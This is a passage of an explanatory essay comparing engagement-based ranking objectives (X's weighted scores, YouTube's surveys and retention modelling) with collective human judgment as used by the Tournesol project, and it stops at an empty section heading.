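# Collective human judgment or engagement metrics as the objective of recommender systems

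## What recommender systems optimise and what is in dispute

Recommender systems are programs that select and order items for a particular person, such as social media posts, videos, songs, news stories or products. Unlike a search engine, a recommender needs no query from the user. Much of what people see online reaches them this way. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), YouTube said that recommendations led to more viewing than search or channel subscriptions did.

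Every recommender system orders items to maximise some quantity, called its ranking objective. The large platforms build theirs mostly from predictions of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour towards an item, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. People disagree about whether platforms should do this, and about what could replace engagement if they did not.

### From a pool of items to a feed

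*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), which has co-authors from companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify, describes a design that most large recommenders share. The system starts with a pool of items. A news organisation may produce all of its own items, a music service gets them from publishers, and a social network accepts whatever its users post. Moderation then removes items that break the platform's rules. Billions of items can remain, too many to examine closely at each visit, so a fast, rough filter (called candidate generation) picks out a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user at that moment. A slower model scores and ranks these candidates. Many systems then re-rank them, comparing the items with one another so that a single topic or source does not fill the feed.

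These steps are unusually easy to see at X (formerly Twitter), which published much of its ranking code in August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one developer's reading of that code, reports that for a single request the system gathers a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. The system also lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, so that the second keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third 43.75 per cent, and it takes a quarter off the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow.

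The dispute over objectives is mostly about the score. A model trained on past behaviour estimates, for this user and this item, the probability of each of several reactions: that the user will like the post, reply to it, share it, block its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products. X writes this in its documentation as

Weighted Score = Σ (weight × P(action))

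where P(action) is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction and Σ means the sum over all the kinds. Reactions that the operator wants to avoid, such as blocks and reports, carry negative weights.

Not every platform works exactly like this. Stray and colleagues describe the score as a weighted combination "or some other function" of the predictions, together with other signals such as the credibility of a source. YouTube says it follows no set formula, because the importance of each signal varies with the user. For example, if someone shares every video they watch, including those they rate one or two stars, their shares count for little. The weighted sum is still a good first model of what large recommenders do, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

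### A worked example

In this invented example, a system has to choose whether to put an angry video about a new law or a video explaining the law at the top of a user's feed. Its model predicts that the user will like the angry video with a probability of 0.08 and comment on it with a probability of 0.06. For the explainer, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.02. The operator may also have a model that predicts whether the user would answer yes to the survey question "Was this worth my time?", with a probability of 0.3 for the angry video and 0.7 for the explainer.

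| Weights | Angry clip | Explainer | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, comment 10 | 0.08 + 0.60 = 0.68 | 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35 | Clip |
| Like 1, comment 1 | 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14 | 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17 | Explainer |
| Like 1, comment 10, survey 1 | 0.68 + 0.30 = 0.98 | 0.35 + 0.70 = 1.05 | Explainer |

The user, the videos and the predictions are the same in every row, so the operator's weights alone decide the order. If a like counts for 1 and there is no survey term, the clip ranks first whenever a comment counts for more than 1.75. If a comment counts for 10, the explainer needs a survey weight above 0.825 to overtake the clip. Even perfect predictions would not help to choose between the rows, because they give only the probability of each reaction. Choosing the weights requires a value judgment about which reactions are worth having, whether or not the engineers who set them think of it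 that way.

The ratio of ten to one is realistic. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reported that X's code gave a like 0.5 points, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that they also compensate for how rare each action is. They therefore don't show that X considers one reply as good as ten likes. If users like posts ten times as often as they reply to them, a weight ten times larger makes replies and likes contribute equally to the score on average. Making them contribute equally is still a decision that the data don't require.

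A second misreading is to assume that a post's reach is proportional to its score. The clip's 0.68 is nearly double the explainer's 0.35, but the clip will not necessarily reach twice as many people. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this point in 2023 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, after Twitter had become the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The gain in reach, which only Twitter could have measured, could have been smaller or larger than that, because reach depends on how users respond to what they see and how the system then responds to them.

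The weights also change. Twitter kept them outside its main code because engineers adjusted them so often, and according to Narayanan it had already revised the published file once by the time he wrote. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the X user Peter Mick put the weight of a like at 0.708 by December 2026 and reported that the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" had changed from −43.2 in August to −55.72. X apparently does not value every reply, since it has written a rule that gives a post no credit for predicted replies if the post solicits them, although Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force.

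In 2023 Narayanan was glad that Twitter's formula apparently ignored how long a user would pause on a post, because rewarding pauses promotes material that people cannot help staring at but would never choose to share. The August 2026 code does reward pauses, adding 0.004 points for each predicted second. Going by the weights alone, a predicted pause of 125 seconds adds as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

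### Who sets the objective now

The platforms' own staff mostly set these numbers. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) reviewed cases in which companies had changed their recommenders to serve a particular value, and found that the process was much the same each time. Designers notice and name a bad outcome, such as clickbait. They collect examples labelled by human workers or users, train a model to recognise more of them, and adjust the ranking accordingly. This process has worked for many problems, but designers address only the problems they can see, which favours the problems of their own social circles and, more seriously, their own moral views. A fix can also create new problems. For example, switching from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but make the app more addictive.

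Advertising revenue clearly influences what recommenders optimise too, though less directly than it might seem. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these measure the attention they can sell to advertisers. Stray, Halevy and colleagues note that subscription services depend on keeping customers, a months-long outcome that current recommenders handle badly, and that even services that sell advertising often use separate systems, with separate objectives, to choose advertisements and content.

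### Behaviour and considered judgment

The survey term in the worked example differs from likes and comments because it records what the user says about the experience rather than what the user does on the platform. Preferences inferred from a person's behaviour are called revealed preferences, while those the person reports when asked are called stated preferences. Engagement metrics rest on revealed preference. Stray, Halevy and colleagues define engagement as behaviours that the operator has picked out because they are "thought to correlate with value" to users, the platform or others. Using engagement metrics as an objective depends on this assumed correlation, but the definition leaves open how strong it is.

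The preferences inferred from users' engagement can differ from those they report. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter's ranking, found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected for them. The gap can also have more mundane causes. For example, older people may read more slowly than younger ones, in which case a system that treats time on a page as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are.

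YouTube has moved from relying on viewers' behaviour towards asking for their judgment. At first it counted clicks. In 2011 its engineers realised that people were clicking through one misleadingly titled video after another to find the one they wanted. YouTube added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. But people also stay up late watching things they later regret, so YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only viewing rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in the survey, so YouTube uses a model trained on the answers it receives to predict everyone else's, and holds back some real answers to check the predictions.

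That last step lets a platform put judgments into the same formula as clicks, but it also means that the judgments in the formula are mostly forecasts. Behavioural data outnumber survey answers by many orders of magnitude, and a forecast of a survey answer can drift from what people would say.

People can state a preference without considering it, as when a viewer taps a star rating between two videos. A deliberated judgment is an assessment that someone gives after reflection, information or discussion, and it takes much more effort. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues suggest, for example, showing users a summary of their past month's recommendations and habits, giving them time to think it over, and then asking how well it matches their goals. This might also reveal higher-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wishing to be less drawn to gossip.

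### The individual and the collective

A recommender system can use evidence from people's behaviour or from their judgments. Either kind of evidence can come from the individual user or from many people together. Critics of engagement often move directly from "clicks are a poor guide to what people value" to "the community should decide what to recommend", which is a separate claim.

A recommender system can rank items by behaviour or by judgment, and either can be pooled across users or predicted for each user. YouTube's front page in 2008 used pooled behaviour, so someone who mostly watched cookery saw the same popular sports and music videos as everyone else. A personalised feed uses the predicted behaviour of one person. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were "worth their time", and a feed that ranked posts by each user's predicted answer would use individual judgment.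 Collective judgment combines many people's judgments of an item into one assessment. Unlike an individual feed, it needs an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for turning those judgments into a single score or ranking.

Personalised feeds are collective only in the sense that they use the behaviour of many people to predict what one person will do. If people who like the same tennis videos as a given viewer also enjoy jazz, YouTube may recommend jazz to that viewer, even though none of them has given an opinion on what anybody else ought to see.

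An argument against clicks supports only the use of better evidence about each user. Justifying collective judgment requires a reason why the individual's own verdict, even a considered one, should not be final. A YouTube viewer, for example, may sincerely report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company still does not want to recommend them. For news and information, YouTube relies on human evaluators, who rate the quality of videos under published guidelines and whose ratings train a model that covers the rest. The other reasons concern people other than the user who receives the recommendation. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues mention driving directions that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods, harming residents who may never have used the app. They also observe that users care about what other users see, for example when they flag a post as misinformation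 after reading and disbelieving it.

"Collective" judgment can mean several things. YouTube, for example, recruits and trains its evaluators, so their ratings are not the collective judgment of its users.

### Three positions and four questions

Defenders of engagement metrics argue that people's behaviour, recorded at a scale no survey can match, is the best available evidence of what they value, and that operators should correct its faults rather than abandon it. Advocates of collective judgment argue that systems that shape what billions of people see should rank items by what many people together judge, on reflection, to be worth recommending. The Tournesol project already does this for videos. Advocates of individual choice argue that each user should be able to set their own objective, rather than have a company or a crowd set it for everybody. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control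 and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents one tool for this, MySky, which lets users of the social network Bluesky inspect and change their feed.

The three disagree on four questions. The first is whether engagement tracks what people value or mainly what holds their attention. The second is whether anyone can measure considered preferences well enough, and for enough items, to rank by them. The third is whose judgments should count, and how a system should combine them when people disagree. The fourth is what happened to users and platforms when someone changed the ranking.

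## The case for engagement metrics

Most defenders of engagement metrics value clicks as evidence of what people want, not for their own sake. Their first argument for using this evidence is that it is plentiful.

### Why platforms rely on behaviour

Behavioural data are far more plentiful than survey answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a questionnaire on about 0.5 per cent of video views and that viewers answer fewer than 2 per cent of those questionnaires. That is at most one answer per 10,000 views, whereas every view leaves a record of how long the person watched. YouTube says its system learns from more than 80 billion signals every day.

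Behaviour is also specific to the person and the moment. Cunningham (2023), a former platform data scientist, explains in *Ranking by Engagement* that the best predictors of engagement are often how much a user has engaged with similar items and how much other users have engaged with the same item. A platform can collect both without surveying anyone. It can therefore find viewers for a video about repairing one model of sewing machine, which no panel of raters would reach. It can also detect that someone watches news in the morning and comedy at night, an example from a YouTube director in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube’s Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025).

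Time spent watching something is some evidence that the viewer values it, because they could have spent that time on something else. A survey answer takes one tap and commits the person to nothing, so someone can praise documentaries in surveys and watch cookery shows every night. Jonathan Stray, a researcher who wants platforms to look beyond engagement, accepted part of this argument in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, agreeing that people spend more of their time on things that matter to them. The argument is much stronger for a two-hour film than for a click or a brief pause, which take almost no time.

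Ranking by behaviour also seems to spare the company from judging what is good. According to Cunningham, engineers often argue that engagement reveals users' preferences and that evaluating quality on their behalf is paternalistic. Companies have political reasons to agree. After critics attacked Facebook in 2016 for using human judgment to choose "trending" topics, the company replaced many such projects with automatic systems. In 2020 it told its News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to refer only to users' preferences.

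Engagement also brings in revenue. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) tested a new recommendation method on a video platform with 500 million monthly users, whose parent company earns about 1.7 US cents per view. If every user responded like those in the experiment, and revenue grew in proportion to views, the method would bring in an extra $101–108 million a year. Such revenue pays for a service that many users get free. Stray and colleagues point out that even operators that do not aim for profit need their recommenders to be useful to them in some way.

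### Long-term return as the objective

The more careful argument for engagement metrics is that engagement is a means to retention, or users continuing to return to the service. Companies usually measure retention by counting daily active users. Cunningham writes that company leaders care most about retention in the long run and would give up a lot of engagement for more of it.

Whether platforms "maximise engagement" depends on which objective one means. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels of objective in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a review that came out of a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included staff of seven large platforms. A company may set a goal for daily active users, judge its teams by experiments lasting 6 to 12 months, decide after one or two weeks whether to launch a feature, and rank posts by predicted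 clicks. Clicks typically count only in launch decisions and ranking.

Ranking by predicted engagement seems to bring people back. In the experiments that Cunningham summarises, it produced 1 to 9 per cent more daily active users in the long run than chronological feeds did. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that the ranked feeds used the platform's full formula, which included many terms besides engagement, so the increase can't all be attributed to engagement.

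Retention is also better evidence of value than a click. Stray considers it a good argument that people who return to a product for months or years are getting something out of it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, says that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, although its model covers only what people choose to watch. This inference seems safer for a subscription service, whose customers decide whether to keep paying, than for a free app that people may open out of habit or because their friends are there.

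Retention is hard to optimise directly. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, explain that return visits are sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation. If a user who saw 200 videos on Monday comes back on Tuesday, it is very difficult to tell which video brought them back. Platforms therefore look for actions that predict return visits. Participants in the workshop thought that actions requiring more time, effort and deliberation, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking, were generally worth more. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) similarly found in observational data that saves and deep engagement with varied content predicted retention best, while large amounts of shallow browsing were often misleading. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025)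 reports that Pinterest gained about 0.1 per cent more active users when it trained part of its recommender to predict which items people would come back to.

YouTube has gone further and built future visits into the ranking score. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a system that imagines the viewer going down a list of videos and, at each one, clicking, moving on or leaving the list. It orders the videos by

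Score = P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

where lift is the satisfaction that the system expects from the viewer's future watching if they click on this video, minus what it expects if they leave the list. Suppose that one video has a click probability of 0.2, a leaving probability of 0.1 and a lift of 3. Its score is 2. A second video, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.1 and a lift of 5, scores 2.5 and goes first, even though the viewer is only half as likely to click on it.

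Subtracting the value of leaving matters because someone who leaves one list may find something better elsewhere on YouTube. When Wu and colleagues set that value to zero, satisfaction from the list rose by 0.2 per cent, which a team measuring only its own page would have counted as an improvement, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46 per cent.

### Correcting behaviour with quality ratings and surveys

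Even a company that cares only about retention has a reason to correct its engagement metrics. Cunningham argues that engagement measures immediate appeal, which works for jokes and pictures because people can judge them on the spot, but works badly for factual claims because an intriguing headline may be false. He compares this to a shop that sells apples by their looks alone and ends up with beautiful, bland apples.

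Two experiments suggest that users react slowly to changes in content quality. Facebook removed some of its quality terms, including the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. In both cases, the usual one- or two-week test would have favoured the lower-quality feed.

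Cunningham puts the point algebraically. Let e be an item's predicted engagement and q its predicted quality, both on standard scales. If the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the item's expected contribution to retention is

w₁e + w₂q, where w₁ = (a − cb) / (1 − c²) and w₂ = (b − ca) / (1 − c²).

Here a is the correlation between engagement and retention, b between quality and retention, and c between engagement and quality. With invented values of a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = −0.2, the weights are about 0.58 for engagement and 0.42 for quality. The weight on quality is higher than its correlation with retention (0.3) because high-quality items tend to be less engaging, so the correlation understates their benefit.

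Platforms measure quality with human raters, automatic classifiers and simple rules. YouTube says in *Recommendations* that it considers a channel's reputation and quality, and that outside evaluators help it understand how an average viewer might perceive a video. For news and information, it asks evaluators whether a video delivers what it promises, what expertise it needs and what reputation the speaker has. To identify "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the rules, evaluators consider whether a video is misleading, insensitive or potentially harmful. YouTube says its 2019 changes led to a 70 per cent drop in US watch time of borderline videos recommended from channels that viewers did not subscribe to.

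The other way to correct engagement metrics is to ask users how satisfied they are. YouTube now gives its algorithm the goals of helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction. Todd Beaupré, a director at YouTube, said in a 2025 interview that the company wants to know how viewers feel about the time they spend, as well as what they do.

Meta and Kuaishou have published results from adding survey answers to their ranking. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (Meta, 2026) reports an experiment with more than ten million users. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14-day experiment that Meta researchers ran on a large platform they do not name. Kuaishou's experiment lasted a week.

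| Source | Question to users | Change in stated reactions | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Are you satisfied with this video? | "Satisfied" answers up 0.5–0.9% | Watch time up 0.5–0.6% |
| Meta | To what extent does this video match your interests? | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.8% | Total engagement up 5.2% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | "Not interested" feedback down 2.6% | Sessions per user up 0.03% |

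In all three experiments, engagement or return visits rose, and users either reported more satisfaction or complained less. This is good evidence for the refined position, since it suggests that behaviour and judgment often agree. Li and colleagues also found that when viewers said a video had left them dissatisfied, they had watched and interacted with it less than usual. But companies are probably more likely to launch and publicise changes that do not drive users away. The results show that surveys can improve ranking without hurting engagement, but they are little help in predicting what a company does when the two conflict.

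### Inferring value from behaviour

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) tried to measure value better using behavioural data itself, rather than adding new information from surveys or raters. They worked on Twitter's notifications, such as a message that several people have just liked a tweet. A user might ignore the notification, click on it, reply to the tweet or retweet it. They wanted to infer from data how much each of these actions should count, rather than set the weights by hand.

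"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" treats value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user valued the tweet and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum of engagement predictions can then be replaced as the objective by P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user valued the tweet given everything the user did.

Nobody can observe V, the value of a tweet to the user, so the method links it to an "anchor", an action whose relation to value the designer is willing to assume. The paper uses the "See less often" button as its anchor and assumes that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. It rejects likes as the anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

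The designer next draws a diagram, called a Bayesian network, showing which actions depend on value and which depend on other actions. For example, users must open a tweet before they can reply to it. The method also assumes that pressing the button does not lead to further actions, and that once someone has pressed it, their earlier actions provide no further information about value.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose that Twitter sends 10,000 notifications and the designer assumes that users value half of them. Users click on 3,000. To estimate how many of these clicks were on unwanted notifications, the designer looks at notifications that Twitter once sent at random, and assumes that users valued none of those. If users clicked on 25 per cent of the random notifications, they presumably clicked on the same share of the 5,000 unwanted ones,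 or 1,250. That leaves 1,750 clicks on valued notifications, so a click implies a 58 per cent chance that the user valued the notification.

Now suppose that users pressed "See less often" after 150 of the 3,000 clicks. By assumption, all 150 tweets were unwanted, so users complain about 12 per cent of the unwanted tweets they click on (150 of 1,250). If users replied to 500 tweets and complained about 6 of them, then at that rate about 50 were unwanted (6 ÷ 0.12). A reply therefore implies about a 90 per cent chance that the user values the tweet. In general, an action is stronger evidence of value when fewer complaints accompany it.

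Using three days of real data, the method estimated the probability of value at 0.652 after a click, 0.836 after a click on a link in the tweet and 0.932 after a reply. It also captured effects of combined actions that a weighted sum would miss. The probability was 0.906 if users entered the app through the notification and then stayed active for a long time, but 0.641 if they were already in the app when they clicked, presumably because they would have stayed anyway.

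These numbers depend heavily on the diagram. The simplest diagram assumes that clicking does not affect how likely a user is to complain. In the invented example, if users complained 200 times in total, this would mean a complaint rate of 4 per cent for all unwanted tweets. At that rate, the 150 complaints after clicks would imply 3,750 unwanted tweets among 3,000 clicks, which is impossible. The simplest diagram failed similarly on Twitter, where it produced mostly negative probabilities. A better diagram that still lacked a link from clicking to complaining gave a click a value of 0.316. This was below the starting assumption of 0.5, so a click counted as evidence that the user did not value the tweet. People often have to open a tweet to discover that they dislike it, and adding this link raised the value to 0.652.

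Milli and colleagues preferred the final diagram because its results matched their expectations, for example that a like indicates more value than a click. They did not compare the results with what users said they valued, which was one of the checks they said such a measure needs. They also warned that using random notifications gives only a rough estimate, since an algorithm that Twitter had trained to attract clicks might raise clicks without raising value. Their method still relies on the designer's judgment, but it replaces a long list of weights with a few explicit assumptions that others can dispute.

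### Who decides on the correction

Engagement metrics need all these corrections, so they are not enough on their own. When Meta checked its earlier rules for inferring users' interests, users confirmed 48.3 per cent of the matches. Its survey model raised this to 63.2 per cent.

Still, that model takes the main system's predictions of behaviour as its inputs, so its forecasts of survey answers depend largely on what users do. Such forecasts can be poor. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with real answers. Even a company that would rather rank by judgment therefore needs behaviour as evidence.

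The claim that nobody needs to decide what is good is much weaker. YouTube's staff write the guidelines that its evaluators follow. In the system that Wu and colleagues describe, the company maximises satisfaction subject to minimum levels for secondary objectives, and it chooses both the objectives and the levels. Companies also overrule both users' behaviour and their survey answers. Cunningham reports that users often engage with, return for and speak fairly well of material that platforms consider sensitive, such as nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics. Platforms demote it anyway, partly from a sense of moral duty and partly because it causes trouble with advertisers, regulators and app stores. They may well be right to do so, but they cannot justify it by users' revealed preferences.

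Surveys do not necessarily let users decide either, because the company chooses the question. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions by how well the answers predicted whether users would return the next day. Asking how likely people were to return raised the accuracy of the predictions from 78 to 83 per cent, while asking whether a video was worth their time did not raise it. Meta's researchers built their ranking signal on the question about returning. This makes sense if the aim is retention, but a company that picks survey questions because they predict return can't use the answers as an independent check on whether returning is good for people. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish longer-run value to users.

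Companies can also choose a question to support a decision they have already made. Cunningham and colleagues write that a company can try different wordings until an innocuous question justifies a more controversial change. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

The people who make these choices often have a stake in the outcome because, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), companies commonly tie employees' performance targets to engagement. An expert group whose proposals appear in KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025) wants platforms to optimise for long-term user value instead. KGI's *Long Term User Value* (2025) treats the settings that users choose for themselves as the most reliable evidence of that value, but acknowledges that only a fraction of users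 change them. On most platforms in the workshop, at most a few per cent of users did so, not counting decisions about whom to follow. A platform that took this advice would still have to infer what nearly all its users want, mostly from their behaviour, and its staff would still decide how far to trust the inference.

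## The case for collective human judgment

Even perfect forecasts of what each user values would not satisfy the advocates of collective judgment, because they regard recommendation as partly a public matter. The fullest statement of their case comes from the researchers behind Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and their comparisons determine each video's public score. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, call a large and trustworthy database of human judgments the first step towards safe recommendation. Their argument, which draws on earlier papers by some of the same people, has roughly four premises:

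1. Recommendation at scale affects people other than the viewer.
2. No ranking is neutral, because leaving a subject out of people's feeds also has effects.
3. Nobody should trust behavioural data, because people can fake or manipulate them.
4. A platform could collect trustworthy human judgments of what it ought to recommend widely.

Conclusion: recommender systems should rank items by those judgments.

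### Effects on people other than the viewer

On 14 March 2020, three days after the World Health Organization described COVID-19 as a pandemic, 39 French science YouTubers released a video urging people to keep their distance and, if possible, stay at home. It got half a million views. In *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms*, Hoang (2020) estimated very roughly that the video saved about ten lives, and that ten million views might have saved hundreds.

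Hoang, who took part in the project, assumed that 80 per cent of viewers were already being careful and that the video persuaded half of the rest. If every view came from a different person, about 50,000 people changed their behaviour. Hoang also assumed that being careful cuts the number of people someone infects from 2 to 0.8, and projected the effect over eight weeks of exponential growth. As Hoang warns, the result is very sensitive to these numbers, so it is weak evidence of how many lives the video saved. The mechanism is much more convincing than the estimate. When a viewer stays at home, many of the people who benefit have never seen the video, so no survey of viewers' satisfaction would record their benefit.

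Recommendations can also affect other people by changing what creators produce. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from engagement ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. This seems to have happened at Facebook. Hoang cites a product manager there who said users had been posting the most extreme material the rules allowed because it was the most likely to go viral. Facebook responded by recommending such material less, which also gave users less reason to post it.

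The premise is much stronger for some subjects than for others. Advice about vaccines affects people who never watch it, but one person's choice to watch comedy or learn to repair a sewing machine makes little difference to anyone else. The argument therefore supports collective judgment for health, news and politics, but doesn't apply to much of an ordinary feed.

Harmful material also spreads by means other than recommenders. *Hold Up*, a French conspiracy documentary about COVID-19, went viral on the video site Vimeo and through shared extracts, and raised more than €330,000 from supporters. In *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health*, Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi (2020) acknowledge this case, along with junk news in WhatsApp groups. They also accept that users may leave for less moderated platforms if recommendations become too worthy, and conclude that recommended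 videos need to be engaging as well as reliable.

### Why no ranking is neutral

Hoang argues that a platform cannot disclaim responsibility for these effects by saying it simply shows people what they want, because a feed has limited space and promoting one subject means that people see less of another. Important information that few people see because other material drowns it out is sometimes called "mute news", and Hoang thinks it may be a greater concern than fake news. YouTube said in 2020 that it had removed 200,000 videos after consulting health authorities about medical misinformation, but removing bad videos does not draw attention to good ones.

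In participatory budgeting, residents propose and choose projects for public money. *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) observes that residents cannot inspect hundreds or thousands of proposals, so the ranking determines which ones they see. A proposal that nobody sees has no chance of being funded, even if no one meant to exclude it.

Reproducing users' existing interests exactly would not be neutral either. The political theorist Ugur Aytac argues in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* that this favours views that are already common and gives minority views less of the visibility they need to persuade the majority.

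I think this premise is true, but it applies equally to collective judgment. Hoang would rather promote a video about eating less meat than one about buying local food, because eating less meat has a larger environmental benefit. Other people will rank these causes differently. Hoang doesn't expect people to agree fully on what is important and concludes that voting is probably necessary. But votes also reflect what most voters already believe.

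In the 1840s the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis made staff wash their hands before delivering babies, and deaths among new mothers in the clinic fell drastically. But he explained the discovery poorly and failed to convince other doctors. Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi, who advocate collective judgment, use the story to show the harm of communicating good information badly. It also illustrates a danger of their approach, because a recommender that ranked medical advice by doctors' collective judgment at the time would presumably have shown Semmelweis's to few people.

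### Whether judgments are harder to fake than clicks

The third premise concerns security. Someone who controls enough accounts can make a video look popular, and a system that learns from clicks will then recommend it. Hoang and colleagues report that Facebook removed billions of fake accounts in a single year. They conclude that nobody should trust an algorithm whose training data are uncontrolled.

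People can fake judgments too, and fake judgments can more easily distort a small database. *Solidago* (2022), a description of Tournesol's scoring system that has since been updated, reports just over 10,000 active users. A thousand fake accounts that got past Tournesol's checks would equal about a tenth of that number, whereas the same thousand would be a negligible share of YouTube's two billion users.

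In 2021, Tournesol verified contributors mainly by checking that they had an email address from an organisation it trusted, such as the WHO or a university. Gmail addresses did not qualify, because one person can easily create many of them. Hoang and colleagues admit that this does not rule out fake accounts and that it excludes most potential contributors. They wanted verified members to be able to vouch for others, but they knew of no reliable way to confirm at scale that each account belongs to a different person. They add that no algorithm can protect a database if most of its sources are malicious.

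The premise therefore supports checking who supplies the data more than replacing clicks with judgments. A platform could count clicks only from verified people. It could also use satisfaction surveys, which are harder to attack than an open website because the platform chooses who receives them. Choosing judgments over clicks requires a different reason, which is that judgments contain information clicks lack.

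### A question about everyone

Tournesol's only default question asks which of two videos "should be largely recommended". This differs from asking whether someone enjoyed a video. A nurse who already knows how vaccines work may find a good explanation boring but still think that far more people should see it. The nurse may also love a three-hour recording of a video game but not want YouTube to recommend it to strangers.

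The nurse might answer "Did you enjoy this?" carelessly or dishonestly, but nobody else is better placed to know whether the nurse enjoyed the video. Answering "Should this be widely recommended?" requires a judgment about everyone, which depends on whether the video is accurate, how other people will react to it and what they would otherwise watch. The nurse could be wrong about any of these, so expertise matters to this question in a way that it does not to the question about enjoyment.

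The questions also produce different kinds of disagreement. If one person enjoys a video and another doesn't, both reports can be true, and a personalised feed can treat the two people differently. If one thinks YouTube should recommend the video widely and the other thinks it shouldn't, they disagree about the same decision, and the site needs an aggregation rule to settle it. Adding up everyone's enjoyment would not settle this disagreement, since it would only show which videos are popular.

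Tournesol also offers nine optional criteria. They include whether a video is "reliable and not misleading", "important and actionable" and resilient to "backfiring risks", meaning it can be shown to all sorts of viewers without causing misunderstandings. Hoang and colleagues expect most contributors to rely on the criteria's names rather than read their definitions. The default question is also vague because it doesn't specify an audience, and a video could be excellent for nurses but useless to most other people.

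People often answer surveys in ways that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. This bias spoils answers about what people enjoy, but it may do less harm to answers about what others should see. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) proposes that a representative sample of the public score news stories for civic value, and that news services use the scores to re-rank stories. It lists social desirability among the limitations of surveys, but suggests that such effects may sometimes help, since the aim is to learn what people think they ought to value. I find this only partly convincing, because someone may praise a dull programme to seem responsible without believing that anyone should watch it.

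Contributors making a judgment about everyone can still move Tournesol's slider as carelessly as they click on a video. Hoang and colleagues expect that many will not think through the side effects of promoting a video widely. They record how long contributors take to answer and how they move the slider, hoping that future research can use this data to identify "volitions", their word for higher-order preferences.

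### Good judgments and good effects

The public health argument for collective judgment is that information and habits are among the best treatments for many conditions, and that recommenders can deliver information to billions of people. YouTube's product chief said in 2018 that recommendations produced 70 per cent of the site's views. Hoang infers that, ignoring knock-on effects, recommending good science videos twice as often would increase their audience by about 70 per cent.

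A video that experts admire may not do any good. Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi cite a randomised trial in which French advertisements telling people to eat five fruits and vegetables a day had a negative effect on what teenagers ate. In another experiment, teenagers read a brochure about either the health risks or the social risks of obesity, then chose a snack as a thank-you present. Of those who read about the social risks, 65 per cent picked the healthy snack, compared with 55 per cent of those who read about the health risks.

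Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi take such results to mean that health campaigns should adapt their arguments to the audience, which recommenders are good at. The results also weaken the case for ranking by judgment alone. Doctors would probably have approved of the fruit and vegetable advertisements, and the problem became clear only when researchers measured what teenagers ate. A platform that wanted to improve public health would need to study people's later behaviour as well as ask which videos deserve a large audience. Tournesol's contributors guess at these effects when they rate videos on its backfiring criterion, but their guesses cannot replace measurements.

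### Experts, volunteers and coverage

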